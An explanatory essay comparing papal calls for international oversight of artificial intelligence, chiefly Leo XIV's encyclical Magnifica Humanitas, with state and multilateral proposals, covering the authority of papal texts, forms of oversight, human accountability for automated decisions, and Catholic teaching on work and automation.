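# Papal calls for international oversight of artificial intelligence, compared with state and multilateral proposals

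## Who speaks for the Catholic Church on AI, and what international oversight can mean

The Vatican has published texts on artificial intelligence since 2020, and two popes, Francis (who died in April 2025) and his successor Leo XIV, have used several of them to ask for international rules. Leo discusses AI at greatest length in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity", 2026), a letter to the whole Church and to anyone else willing to read it. In October 2026 he told AI researchers at the Vatican that many of the ethical principles are already known, and that the world now needs institutions able to put them into practice. Governments, UN bodies and researchers have made their own proposals, ranging from joint declarations to an agency with inspectors. To compare the pope's request with theirs, we need to know how much authority a papal text has, and for whom. We also need to know what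 each proposal means by "oversight", because people use the word for very different arrangements.

### Kinds of papal text

Some papal statements carry more authority than others for the Catholic Church's roughly 1.4 billion members. The most authoritative text on AI so far is an encyclical, a circular letter that a pope writes as a teacher. Popes have issued more than 300 encyclicals since the mid-18th century, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"*. Early ones mostly gave guidance to clergy. Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (1891), on the condition of industrial workers, was the first of the "social encyclicals", which apply Catholic social teaching (the Church's teaching on society, work, politics and peace) to a problem of the day. Reuters (2026) counts some two dozen major papal documents on social justice since then, including John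 XXIII's 1963 appeal for nuclear disarmament and Francis's 2015 document on climate change.

Encyclicals belong to the pope's "ordinary magisterium", his everyday teaching authority, as EWTN News (2026) explains. They rank below infallible definitions, which are very rare (the last dates from 1950). Catholics owe ordinary teaching "religious assent", a phrase from the Catechism quoted in Ascension Press' *A Complete Guide to Pope Leo's First Encyclical*. This means a real willingness to accept what the pope teaches, short of the faith Catholics give to a dogma. The Second Vatican Council's *Lumen Gentium* (1964) gives three signs of how firmly a pope means something: the character of the document, how often he repeats the point and how he words it. Repetition matters most for AI, since two popes have now asked for international rules in several kinds of text.

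How far Catholics must assent also depends on the kind of claim the pope is making. The equal worth of every human being is doctrine, but a call for governments to create a certain kind of international body is a judgement about what would work. The Vatican's doctrinal office conceded in *Donum Veritatis* (1990) that church documents on such practical questions can have deficiencies. A Catholic could therefore accept everything Leo teaches about human dignity and still think, for serious reasons, that a world AI authority would fail.

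A doctrinal note ranks one step below an encyclical. The main one on AI is *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), which two Vatican departments wrote and Francis approved. The essay *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* describes the move from note to encyclical as a leap in authority. The content changed less, since the note already warned against lethal autonomous weapons and applied the principle of subsidiarity to AI. Under that principle, higher authorities support lower ones without taking over what the lower ones can do themselves.

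Popes also write a message for the World Day of Peace, which the Church has kept on 1 January since 1968. It is a short teaching text meant for political leaders as well as Catholics, and Francis devoted the 2024 message to AI. Speeches carry even less weight, though their weight depends on the occasion. They also tend to reach the public through headlines, where small qualifying words get lost. After Leo's speech of 30 October 2026, Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) called the need for institutions the "most urgent" challenge. The Vatican's Italian text, Leo XIV's *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), reads "forse quella più urgente", which means "perhaps the most urgent".

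A pope's answers to journalists on the papal plane carry the least authority. On the flight home from France in September 2026, Leo told reporters that he was not "in panic mode" about an AI catastrophe but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*). Such remarks are good evidence of his views but do not oblige Catholics to share them.

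Diplomatic statements differ from all of these. A Vatican delegate who speaks at a UN meeting in Geneva is stating the Holy See's negotiating position, not teaching Catholics. Some texts fall between teaching and diplomacy. In 2025 and 2026, the AI for Good summit, a UN event in Geneva, received a message in Leo's name signed by Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State and the pope's most senior official.

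### The Holy See in international law

The Holy See is the pope's government, and under international law it can sign treaties and send diplomats. It is distinct from Vatican City, the territory of less than half a square kilometre that Italy recognised as a state in 1929. Between Italy's capture of Rome in 1870 and that recognition, the popes ruled no undisputed territory but still exchanged ambassadors and concluded treaties. This is the usual evidence that the legal standing belongs to the office and does not depend on land. The Holy See now has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states.

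The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since 1964. Under a 2004 General Assembly resolution, it may speak in the general debate, reply to other speakers, circulate documents and co-sponsor draft resolutions that mention it. It may not vote or put forward candidates. Catholics for Choice, an American group that disagrees with the Vatican over abortion and contraception, has argued since 1999 that the Holy See should instead have the standing of a non-governmental organisation, as other religious bodies do.

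The Holy See has the same capacity as a state to enter into treaties. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1971 and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for talks on autonomous weapons, in 1997. In September 2017 it was among the first to ratify the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It has also belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1957. If states negotiated an AI treaty or founded an AI agency, the Holy See could therefore take part in the drafting and join.

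The Holy See would give up little by signing such an agreement, though, because it has no AI industry to restrain and no army to disarm. For the same reason, its influence in such talks would come almost entirely from persuasion. It has also had no single office in charge of the subject. In May 2026 Leo approved a commission on AI with members from seven Vatican bodies, to share information and to coordinate policy on the Holy See's own use of the technology.

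### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo raised the encyclical's theme on 10 May 2025, two days after his election, when he told the cardinals that the Church was facing "another industrial revolution" along with new developments in AI, and linked this to Leo XIII. He signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it on 25 May, for the first time without a Latin version. It is about 42,300 words long in English, although The Pillar's reader's guide, *‘Magnifica humanitas’* (2026), gives about 38,000. LaPresse (2026) counts 245 numbered paragraphs, and Leo and his commentators cite the text by paragraph number.

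The first of the five chapters is a history of Catholic social teaching, and the second sets out its principles, such as the common good and solidarity. In the third, Leo discusses AI itself, including the concentration of digital power, responsibility for what AI systems do, and philosophies whose proponents hope to engineer a better human being. The fourth chapter covers truth, education, work and freedom, and the fifth covers war and peace. The material on international institutions is scattered. Leo cited paragraph 64, from the chapter on principles, when he asked for such institutions in October 2026, and paragraph 110, from the chapter on technology, for his phrase about "disarming" AI.

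Pope Leo presented his encyclical himself at the Vatican's New Synod Hall, a task most popes have left to cardinals. He was joined by two cardinals, two theologians and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who leads a team that studies the inner workings of AI models. Church leaders and executives from Silicon Valley firms, including Google, had already been meeting for nearly a decade in the "Minerva Dialogues", according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

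In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He concluded that people outside those pressures must watch the companies and tell them when they fail. He also said that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains from AI with poorer countries. Leo thanked him and accepted, in the name of the Church, the invitation "to walk together". Olah asked for informed critics, who have no power to make a company do anything. Leo goes further in the encyclical, calling for political intervention that can slow the technology down.

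Leo also says that Catholic social teaching supplies principles, not technical solutions (paragraphs 24 and 27). He describes it as a process of shared discernment, in which the Church works out with others what those principles require in new conditions. He told the audience in his address at the *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026), "We do not possess technical answers". An encyclical is therefore the wrong place to look for a draft treaty or a computing threshold above which a company should need a licence. This keeps the pope from pronouncing on engineering, but it leaves a good deal open, because governments that agree on every principle can still disagree about who should oversee whom.

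### Forms of oversight, from weakest to strongest

International oversight here means any arrangement in which bodies beyond a single state set standards for AI, examine it, or enforce limits on it. These forms differ in how much freedom a state or company gives up, and other fields have working examples of each.

| Form | How it works | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Governments or companies declare the values they intend to follow. | Universal Declaration of Human Rights |
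| Scientific assessment | Experts review the evidence on a common mandate; governments decide what to do about it. | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Common standards | An international body writes rules specific enough for everyone to apply in the same way. | Codex Alimentarius, for food safety |
| Reporting and audit | Those under the rules disclose what they do, and outsiders check it against the standard. | The UN aviation agency's audits of national regulators |
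| Inspection | Inspectors have a right of entry and take their own measurements. | IAEA checks on nuclear material |
| Licensing | Nobody may go ahead without permission, which the authority can refuse or withdraw. | International Seabed Authority, for deep-sea minerals |
| Prohibition | Everyone gives up a certain activity or product. | Biological Weapons Convention |

Arrangements lower in the table impose heavier constraints on paper, but they are not always more effective. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states renounce a whole class of weapons, but they have never agreed on inspectors to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after ratifying it. The climate panel cannot give orders to anyone, yet governments use its reports as a basis for negotiation.

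The forms of oversight also depend on one another. Auditors need a standard to audit against. Inspectors need something they can find and measure, which in the nuclear case is uranium and plutonium, but the equivalent for software is much less obvious. A licensing authority must be able to tell a dangerous system from a harmless one before anyone uses it.

At every level, an arrangement can also be voluntary or legally binding, and the party accountable under it can be a state or a company. A company that invites auditors in can stop inviting them, whereas a state that wants to leave a treaty normally has to give notice and accept the diplomatic consequences.

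Leo's wording in October 2026, "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", belongs somewhere in the middle of the table. It is hard to place more exactly because "independent oversight" could mean an auditor who reads a company's reports or an inspector who can enter a data centre. He clearly wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Texts from 2020 to late 2026

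- 28 February 2020: Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary list of principles; the first signatories include the Pontifical Academy for Life (the Vatican's bioethics body), Microsoft and IBM.
- 8 December 2023: Francis's message for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024, with a request for a binding treaty on AI.
- 24 January 2024: Francis's message for World Communications Day, on AI and "the wisdom of the heart".
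- 14 June 2024: Francis's speech on AI to the leaders of the G7.
- 28 January 2025: *Antiqua et Nova*, the doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence.
- 10 May 2025: Leo XIV's address to the cardinals, with AI as a reason for his choice of name.
- July 2025: message to the AI for Good summit in Leo's name, the subject of The Catholic Herald's *Artificial Intelligence challenges ‘tranquility of order’* (2025).
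- 10 November 2025: Leo XIV's message to a congress on AI and medicine.
- 5 December 2025: Leo XIV's address to the conference "Artificial Intelligence and Care of Our Common Home".
- February 2026: *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, a critique of transhumanism and posthumanism by the International Theological Commission, a Vatican advisory body.
- 15 May 2026: *Magnifica Humanitas* (publication on 25 May).
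- 22 May 2026: Leo's address to a Vatican conference on AI, education and communication, which Watkins (2026) reported for Vatican Media.
- 25 May 2026: Leo's address at the presentation of the encyclical.
- 8 July 2026: Leo XIV's message to the AI for Good summit, again with Parolin's signature.
- 21 August 2026: Leo XIV's address to the International Catholic Legislators Network, on human dignity and AI.
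- 21 September 2026: Leo's call for AI that does not deepen divisions, in Reuters' *Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions* (2026).
- 28 September 2026: Leo's remarks to journalists on the flight from France.
- 30 October 2026: Leo's address on international institutions, to a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life held with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of AI.

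## Human dignity and the demand that people stay responsible for decisions

Leo's case for overseeing AI begins with the people it affects, such as an applicant rejected by a bank's software or a traveller flagged by a border database. In *Magnifica Humanitas* he argues that these people have a worth that nobody had to grant them, and that someone must therefore answer for what happens to them. Much of this argument depends on what he means by "dignity", a word people use in several incompatible ways.

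### Four senses of dignity

In paragraph 52 Leo takes over a distinction from the Vatican's *Dignitas Infinita* (2024). The Vatican's doctrinal office decided to draft this declaration in 2019, partly because people had come to understand dignity so differently. It has four senses:

- Ontological dignity belongs to a person simply because she exists and, in the Church's account, because God created and loves her. Millennial Journal's *Key Quotes from Dignitas Infinita* (2025) gives the declaration's word for it, "indelible".
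- Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom. As The Irish Catholic's *Dignitas Infinita* explains, someone who acts against a properly formed conscience can lose moral dignity but never ontological dignity.
- Social dignity depends on living conditions, which extreme poverty can make unworthy of a human being.
- Existential dignity concerns how a person experiences her own life. Someone with a serious illness or an addiction may feel that her life is undignified even if she has enough money.

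Only ontological dignity can support Leo's argument, because a person can gain or lose the other three kinds. If a fair hearing depended on moral dignity, a convicted fraudster would have no claim to one. If it depended on social dignity, the poorest people would have the weakest claim. Existential dignity can change with a person's health or mood. Ontological dignity does not depend on the ability to reason, so a newborn has as much of it as a judge.

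Nothing can reduce a person's ontological dignity, but it still needs protection because people can act as if it were not there. A wrongly refused loan leaves the applicant's ontological dignity intact but may damage her social dignity, for instance by keeping her in a damp flat. The bank owes her an explanation because of her ontological dignity.

### The argument in five steps

Leo does not set out his reasoning as a proof, but it comes down to this:

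1. Every person has a worth that she did not earn and cannot lose.
2. Some decisions treat people as worth more or less than others, or settle what chances they get in life.
3. Whoever makes such a decision needs a conscience, and someone must be answerable for the result.
4. AI systems have no conscience and cannot bear responsibility (paragraph 99).
5. So people must make these decisions and answer for them (paragraphs 102 to 105).

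The conclusion demands that someone be answerable for each decision and that people make the decision themselves. The first demand is much easier to defend. It requires a person or organisation to be responsible for the machine, but it does not require human judgement in every case. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, for example, a court can order the bank to pay even though no employee made the decision. The second demand depends on the claim about conscience, and a sceptic could reply that a lending decision needs accuracy and has little to do with conscience.

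Pope Francis gave the best answer when he warned that algorithms must not exclude mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change. On this view, conscience includes the ability to notice when a sensible rule gives a cruel result in a particular case, and to depart from the rule. Software can apply exceptions that its designers foresaw, but it is partly an empirical question whether it can recognise one they did not foresee. Leo's argument would be safer if it did not depend on the answer.

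In his address of October 2026, Leo XIV applied his strictest rule to decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force, which must stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". For other uses of AI, he asked that people be able to examine and challenge decisions and obtain a remedy for harm. The English version of the speech, which *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces, gives the example of a person on a "target list". The Italian version refers to a list of suspects, which extends the example to ordinary police work as well as war.

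Pope Leo XIV had raised the subject in August with the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, whose field is public administration. *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* (Hale, 2026) reports that he called it a serious problem today that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". The strict rule does not cover banks and employers unless one reads "freedom" very broadly.

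### What AI lacks

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the doctrinal note that preceded the encyclical, gives the fullest defence of step 4. Much of the text concerns what a human being is, but Commonweal observed that journalists mostly reported its passages on regulation.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note from two Vatican departments, argues that "intelligence" means one thing in AI research and another in a person. In AI research, a system counts as intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it arrives at them. Under the Turing test, for example, a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person and includes both step-by-step reasoning (*ratio*, in medieval terms) and a direct grasp of what is true (*intellectus*). It also develops through a body and among other people, so a child learns what pain is by falling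 over, while a language model learns from what people have written about it.

The document concludes from this that only a human being is a moral agent, someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences, so ultimate responsibility for a decision made with AI stays with the people who use it. It calls AI "a tool, not a person". Leo repeats the point in paragraph 99, writing that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means.

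How intelligence is defined also matters for human dignity. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that if people come to see human and machine intelligence as the same sort of thing, they may start to value each other for the work they can do. An unconscious patient or a frail old man would then be valued less. This concern does not depend on machines having weaknesses, and it becomes more pressing as they improve, because a society that ranked people by performance would find most people less and less useful.

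The note is less consistent about whether AI's limits are permanent. It says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether a better model might one day do so. Elsewhere it says that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy.

Researchers dispute these premises. According to The Immanent Frame, Christopher Olah of Anthropic spoke at the encyclical's launch of "functional equivalents of human emotions" inside advanced models. A functional equivalent of fear would be an internal state that does what fear does in a person, such as making the system more cautious, whether or not the system feels anything. The Vatican's drafters would answer that a state can serve the same function as an emotion without being experienced. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind disagree, because they hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role, and no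 agreed experiment can settle the matter. The drafters' confidence comes from the doctrine that body and soul form a single nature and that the human spirit normally knows things through the body, so someone who does not hold that doctrine has less reason to be sure.

However, Leo could argue for human responsibility without claiming that AI systems feel nothing. A toddler feels pain, yet no court would hold a toddler liable for a broken contract. Similarly, being able to feel would not make a model able to answer for refusing a loan. It has no money to compensate anyone, and its owner can copy, alter or delete it. Discovering that a model had feelings would refute the claim that AI systems are merely tools, but people would still have to answer for its decisions.

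### Why Leo opposes legal status for machines

In October Leo also rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts and go to court in one's own name. He said granting them could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to "confront a faceless entity", in the English that Marcus quotes. In 2017 the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that a robot could itself be liable for damage. The Commission never proposed such a law.

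If an AI system could be a legal person, a lender might hand its decisions to one that has no money, and an applicant who won a case against it would collect nothing.

Yet companies are legal persons without a conscience, and the Church's own law gives legal personality to dioceses and parishes. Injured people can usually get some redress from them because they have assets and human officers with duties. Leo's objection is therefore strong against giving AI legal status alone, but weaker if the law also requires insurance and a named person in charge. It also doesn't answer people who want rights for AI systems for the systems' own sake, because they think such systems might be able to suffer. His only reply to them is the disputed premise in paragraph 99.

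### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The bank's model compares her income, debts and payment history with those of past borrowers and puts her risk of default at 9 per cent. The bank's limit is 8 per cent, so the system sends a refusal, and no employee sees her application. What would Leo's demands require?

To challenge a bank's decision, a loan applicant first has to know that software made it, and she needs reasons specific enough to dispute. She cannot dispute "Your score was too low," but if the bank tells her it counted a missed payment in March, she can produce the receipt. The Vatican document concedes that very deep neural networks make it hard to understand how a system reached its result. A bank can use a simpler model, or it can tell her which changes in her file would have reversed the outcome, although the second method only partly explains how the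 model works.

Next, a person has to review the case. Leo's three adjectives for oversight of the gravest decisions are also a useful test of this review. It is effective if the reviewer can overturn the refusal, informed if she has the applicant's papers and knows where the model tends to go wrong, and responsible if she or the bank must answer for the outcome. An employee who confirms 200 refusals an hour fails all three parts of the test, even though a human is formally involved.

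If the refusal was a mistake, the bank should correct the record and reopen the application. If the woman lost a flat in the meantime, she may need compensation too. The bank should also look for other customers affected by the same error.

Parts of this are already law. Under the EU's data protection rules, people can generally contest a decision made by software alone, and demand that a human intervene, if the decision affects them significantly. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing a loan, but federal law does not require them to have a person review the refusal. A commentator at Duke University, writing about Leo's passages on surveillance, proposes adding privacy rights that individuals can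 enforce in court. The same reasoning applies to loans, because a right to appeal does little for borrowers if only the bank judges the appeal.

*Antiqua et Nova* makes a harder demand when it cites Francis's warning that past behaviour should not deny anyone the chance to change. Taken literally, this would rule out most lending, because lenders rely on repayment records, as they did long before computers. A workable version would remove old defaults from credit files after some years, as American credit reports do with most defaults after seven, and let applicants show that their circumstances have changed.

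The scheme is even harder to carry out in hiring. An employer with 3,000 applicants would need 500 hours for a person to spend ten minutes on each. Reviewing only the appeals would take less time. If one applicant in twenty complained and each review took half an hour, the total would be 75 hours. But someone else may have the job by then, so the remedy would probably be money or a chance at the next vacancy.

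A single complainant also cannot see a pattern. A rejected man of 55 does not know that the software turned down nearly everyone over 50, but an auditor with all 3,000 results could find out in an afternoon. This could happen without anyone at the company wishing older applicants harm, which fits Leo's remark, quoted in David Scheffer's *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, that unjust structures can "produce inequality almost automatically".

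### Human decision-makers are biased too

A person might not have treated the applicants better, since having a conscience does not always prevent discrimination. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered American job advertisements with about 5,000 fictitious CVs. CVs with names common among white Americans drew roughly 50 per cent more calls from employers than equally good ones with names common among black Americans.

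This weakens the claim that a human decision is better because a human makes it. Software is even easier to test for bias, since an auditor can run the same CV through it a thousand times under different names, which would be impractical with a recruiter. The danger is scale. A prejudiced manager affects one company's applicants, but if hundreds of employers buy the same model, the same person can be rejected by all of them.

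Human review can also become a pretence. People who check a machine's recommendations all day tend to accept them, and they then take the blame for judgements they hardly made. *Antiqua et Nova* warns against this kind of dependence. The evidence does not support treating human review of every recommendation as oversight in itself. Only the part of Leo's argument about answering for decisions still holds. An applicant who faces a biased manager or a biased model needs the same things: a reason for the decision, someone with the power to change it, and a court if that fails.

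### Who chooses the values

AI researchers often call their task "alignment", or making a system act in keeping with human values or intentions. Typically a company decides how its model should behave, then trains it on examples and on ratings of its answers until it mostly behaves that way. Leo holds in paragraph 107 that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values.

His point concerns systems that work as planned. An employer might want staff who will never join a trade union, and its hiring model might learn to identify them without error. The model would be perfectly aligned with the employer, and the harm would come from what the employer wanted. Better alignment techniques would make matters worse, because they would give the people in charge a tool that carries out their wishes more reliably.

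Leo returned to this with Catholic legislators in August 2026. The National Catholic Reporter quotes him as saying that laws and independent oversight help ensure "that no single ideology or interest dictates the values" in AI systems. He also worried about poorer nations' reliance on wealthier ones, and *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he warned of "economic colonialism". The AI systems a country imports may reflect the priorities of others.

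Somebody has to choose the values, and Leo's criterion rules out a monopoly by a company or a government. It does not settle whether a parliament should set limits, companies should consult the public, or users should pick among models with different values. He also could not leave the choice entirely to a procedure. If a large and representative assembly approved a hospital system that put disabled patients last, he would still reject it, because he holds that ontological dignity is not open to a vote. His position therefore resembles a constitution with a bill of rights, in which many people take part in the choice but some results are forbidden. People who disagree with the Church about which results to forbid, particularly over the status of the unborn, will want to know who decides that.

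### Human rights without the theology

Most governments will not base a law on the belief that God made human beings in his image. The Church usually replies that they do not have to. National Catholic Register's *‘Dignitas Infinita’ and the Roots of Human Dignity* cites the declaration's claim that "reason alone" can recognise human dignity, while revelation deepens that knowledge. A sceptic may find this unconvincing, since many reasonable people have failed to recognise human dignity. International law offers a firmer shared basis because states have already agreed to it.

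Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, argues that the encyclical closely echoes established legal principles. He cites the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights mainly in connection with Leo's teaching on war. On companies, he cites the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, and he reads the whole encyclical as an updated account of corporate social responsibility. This similarity does not prove that the law could replace the theology, but the five steps can help test whether it could.

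There is little to dispute in steps 1 and 2. On step 1, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) opens by stating that all human beings are born "free and equal in dignity and rights". Its drafters left God out of the explanation for this equality so that states with different beliefs could vote for it, and human rights law has worked without an agreed explanation ever since.

Existing human rights documents cover answerability fairly well. Article 8 of the Declaration promises an effective remedy in national courts, but only for acts that violate fundamental rights. A bank that turns down applicants because they are women would probably violate such a right, while one that misreads an applicant's payslip probably would not, although Leo's argument covers both. Human rights treaties also primarily bind states, so the applicant depends on her own country's laws to hold the bank responsible.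 The Guiding Principles ask companies to respect human rights and help put right the harm they cause, but they are not legally binding.

Human rights law gives the claim about conscience the least support. The main human rights treaties predate modern AI, and their drafters assumed a human judge or official without writing the requirement down. A secular philosopher might still defend the claim, perhaps by arguing that respect for a person includes having her case heard by someone who knows what a refusal feels like, but that is a moral argument that existing treaties do not settle. Human rights can therefore largely justify Leo's demand for accountability, while his demand that people make the decisions themselves needs further premises, religious or otherwise.

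CEPA's *AI Confesses Without Penance* doubts that even this much is universal. It places the encyclical in a Western, liberal and humanist tradition and contrasts it with China's approach, which puts collective harmony before individual rights and state authority before independent oversight. The contrast is real but incomplete. A Chinese diplomat, Peng Chun Chang, was among the main drafters of the Universal Declaration. China's 2021 personal information law also lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them and refuse decisions made by automated means alone. Chinese legislators reached that rule without Leo's account of the person. But anyone who wanted to enforce it would have to go to courts that answer to the Communist Party, which is far from the independent oversight Leo has in mind.

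## Work: from the factory question of 1891 to automation by AI

An applicant wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software can ask for a review, but a clerk who loses her job to the same software has no similar recourse, because nobody has made a mistake about her. Popes have written about workers in her position since 1891. Leo XIV does so in paragraphs 148 to 164 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where much of what he asks for comes from two earlier encyclicals.

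### Wages, unions and property in 1891

Leo XIII wrote in *Rerum Novarum* about factory workers who had lost the protection of the old guilds and got nothing in its place. He thought a few very rich men had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself".

Employers of the time answered complaints about pay by saying that the worker had agreed to the wage, so justice required only that they pay it in full. Leo XIII replied that work has two features. It is personal, because the effort belongs to the worker, and if that were all, he could sell it for as little as he liked. It is also necessary, because he needs the wage to live. Everyone has a duty to stay alive and therefore a right to what that requires, which a poor man can get only by working. Leo concluded that a wage must at least support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", whatever wage was agreed, and that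 a worker who accepts less because he has no better offer is a victim of injustice.

Leo XIII preferred to have wages and hours set by boards or associations that knew the trade, rather than by the state. Unions mattered most to him. He argued that people have a natural right to form them, and that a state that forbids them contradicts itself, since citizens form a state out of the same impulse to join together. He was less supportive of strikes, which he thought good laws would prevent by removing the grievances behind them. In his view, government should step in where nothing else can prevent a harm, and only as far as the harm requires.

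Leo XIII opposed the socialists outright on property. He argued that a worker who saves part of his pay and buys a field has only changed the form of his wages, so taking the field amounts to taking the wages. But he also wanted laws that would help as many workers as possible become owners, which he expected to narrow the gap between rich and poor. Leo XIV has a similar worry about who owns data and algorithms.

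Automation exposes a gap in the 1891 argument about wages, which establishes what employers owe their workers but depends on someone hiring the poor. A company that replaces 300 packers with robots and pays its ten remaining technicians well fully meets that standard.

### Work as good for the person

John Paul II (1981) had worked in a quarry and a chemical plant during the German occupation of Poland. In *Laborem Exercens*, he wrote that people need work for more than the pay.

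He distinguishes two senses of work. In the objective sense, work is what people produce and the tools they use, such as ploughs and microprocessors. In the subjective sense, it is the activity of a person who plans, decides and develops by working. He puts the subjective sense first, so the value of a job depends mainly on the fact that a person does it, and a cleaner's work has the same basic worth as a surgeon's. He says work is good for people even when it is hard, because through it a person becomes "more a human being".

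On this account, technology is normally an ally because it makes work easier and increases how much people can produce. It becomes almost an enemy when it takes away a job's satisfaction and responsibility, or the job itself, or when the worker ends up serving the machine. Higher pay would compensate for some of this but would not make a dull job interesting again.

John Paul also teaches the "priority of labour over capital". He argues, partly from history, that every machine is the product of earlier human work and so should serve workers. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people fits this description fairly well, although the principle does not settle what anyone owes those writers.

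John Paul considers unemployment an evil in all cases. He argues that society owes unemployed workers and their families enough to live on, on the principle that the world's goods exist for everyone. Society must also try to keep work available through planning, education and agreements between countries. His warning of an "unemployment of intellectuals", in which more and more people earn degrees while demand for their labour falls, is still relevant.

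### What Leo XIV asks of employers

Leo XIV applies these ideas to AI. He argues that work forms people and gives them a part in the life of their society, while income support can only keep an unemployed person fed. He concludes that profit cannot justify systematically sacrificing jobs. In paragraph 156 he asks that automation come with retraining, participation by the workers it affects, and verifiable protection of employment. The European Centre for Labour Issues (EZA) welcomed his emphasis on trade unions, which he wants to represent people in new forms of employment too.

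If Leo's claim about income support is wrong, a government could let automation proceed, tax the proceeds and send everyone a cheque. The best-known evidence for his claim dates from the early 1930s, when Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Most families received some relief and everyone had time to spare, yet people borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of clubs and walked more slowly down the street. The relief was meagre, so poverty may explain part of this.

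Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. Their daily routine had changed little, but they were no longer expected to have a job. If that expectation causes most of the distress of unemployment, people without jobs might suffer less in a society that expected less paid work.

*Magnifica Humanitas: Purpose, Thread, New Ideas, and the Missing Theology of Labor*, an essay on the website Catholic Stand, makes a related criticism from within the Church. It argues that Leo falls back on the categories of 1891 and 1981, which presuppose that people normally work for wages, just when AI puts that in doubt. The criticism is partly fair. John Paul's idea of work is broad enough to include raising children or cooking for a parish kitchen, and Leo could have built more on it. But unpaid work rarely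 brings bargaining power. A packer can strike, whereas someone who lives on state payments depends on the goodwill of the voters who fund them. That is a reason to care about paid jobs, even for people who find nothing ennobling in them.

A promise to protect workers from automation can be verified if it is specific. For example, an insurer with 400 claims handlers might buy a system that can settle 60 per cent of claims by itself. A union or labour inspector could check whether the insurer kept a promise to dismiss nobody for two years and to pay for courses that lead to named vacancies, but nobody could check a promise to "put people first". German law already gives workers some say at this stage. Since 2021 a works council, the body that employees elect to represent them within a firm, has been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess an AI system.

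It is harder to be sure that retraining works. In 2018, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found that, on average, the programmes made almost no difference in the first year. The gains appeared two or three years later, especially where people had learned new skills. A claims handler with a mortgage cannot easily wait that long, so she will need income support first, even if Leo is right that it isn't enough.

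The insurer could also shrink without breaking its promise. If a tenth of the handlers leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will have 324 after two years without dismissing anyone. The losers are the people who would have applied for those jobs, and they have no union or seat on the works council.

### National solutions or international rules

In paragraph 153 Leo looks for national and local solutions, but in paragraphs 155 and 163 he also asks for international regulation and cooperation. These approaches can conflict. Retraining depends on which jobs are available nearby, and dismissal law depends on national courts, so a world body would probably manage both badly. But if one country makes automation expensive, an insurer may move its claims office abroad, and if every government fears this, none will act.

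States gave much the same reason when they founded the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919. According to the preamble of its constitution, any nation that fails to adopt humane conditions of labour makes it harder for others to improve theirs. An international minimum, which national laws can exceed, would satisfy all three of Leo's paragraphs. John Paul had already asked for labour treaties of this kind, under which each state would keep its sovereign right to plan and organise work at home.

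### How the ILO makes and supervises a convention

The ILO, now a UN agency with 187 member states, writes treaties called conventions. Its *Rules of the Game* (2019) recounts that the organization's founders feared unjust working conditions would cause enough unrest to endanger world peace. They gave employers and workers a part in drafting the rules. Each country sends four voting delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers.

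A new ILO convention usually takes two conferences. Delegates discuss a draft at the first and a revised text at the second, according to UN Today's *How are international labour standards born*. Under the ILO constitution, adoption requires two-thirds of the votes cast. Every member government must then submit the convention to its parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, even if it voted against it. A government does not have to ratify the convention, but if it does not, it must report, when the ILO requests it, on how its own law compares and what prevents ratification.

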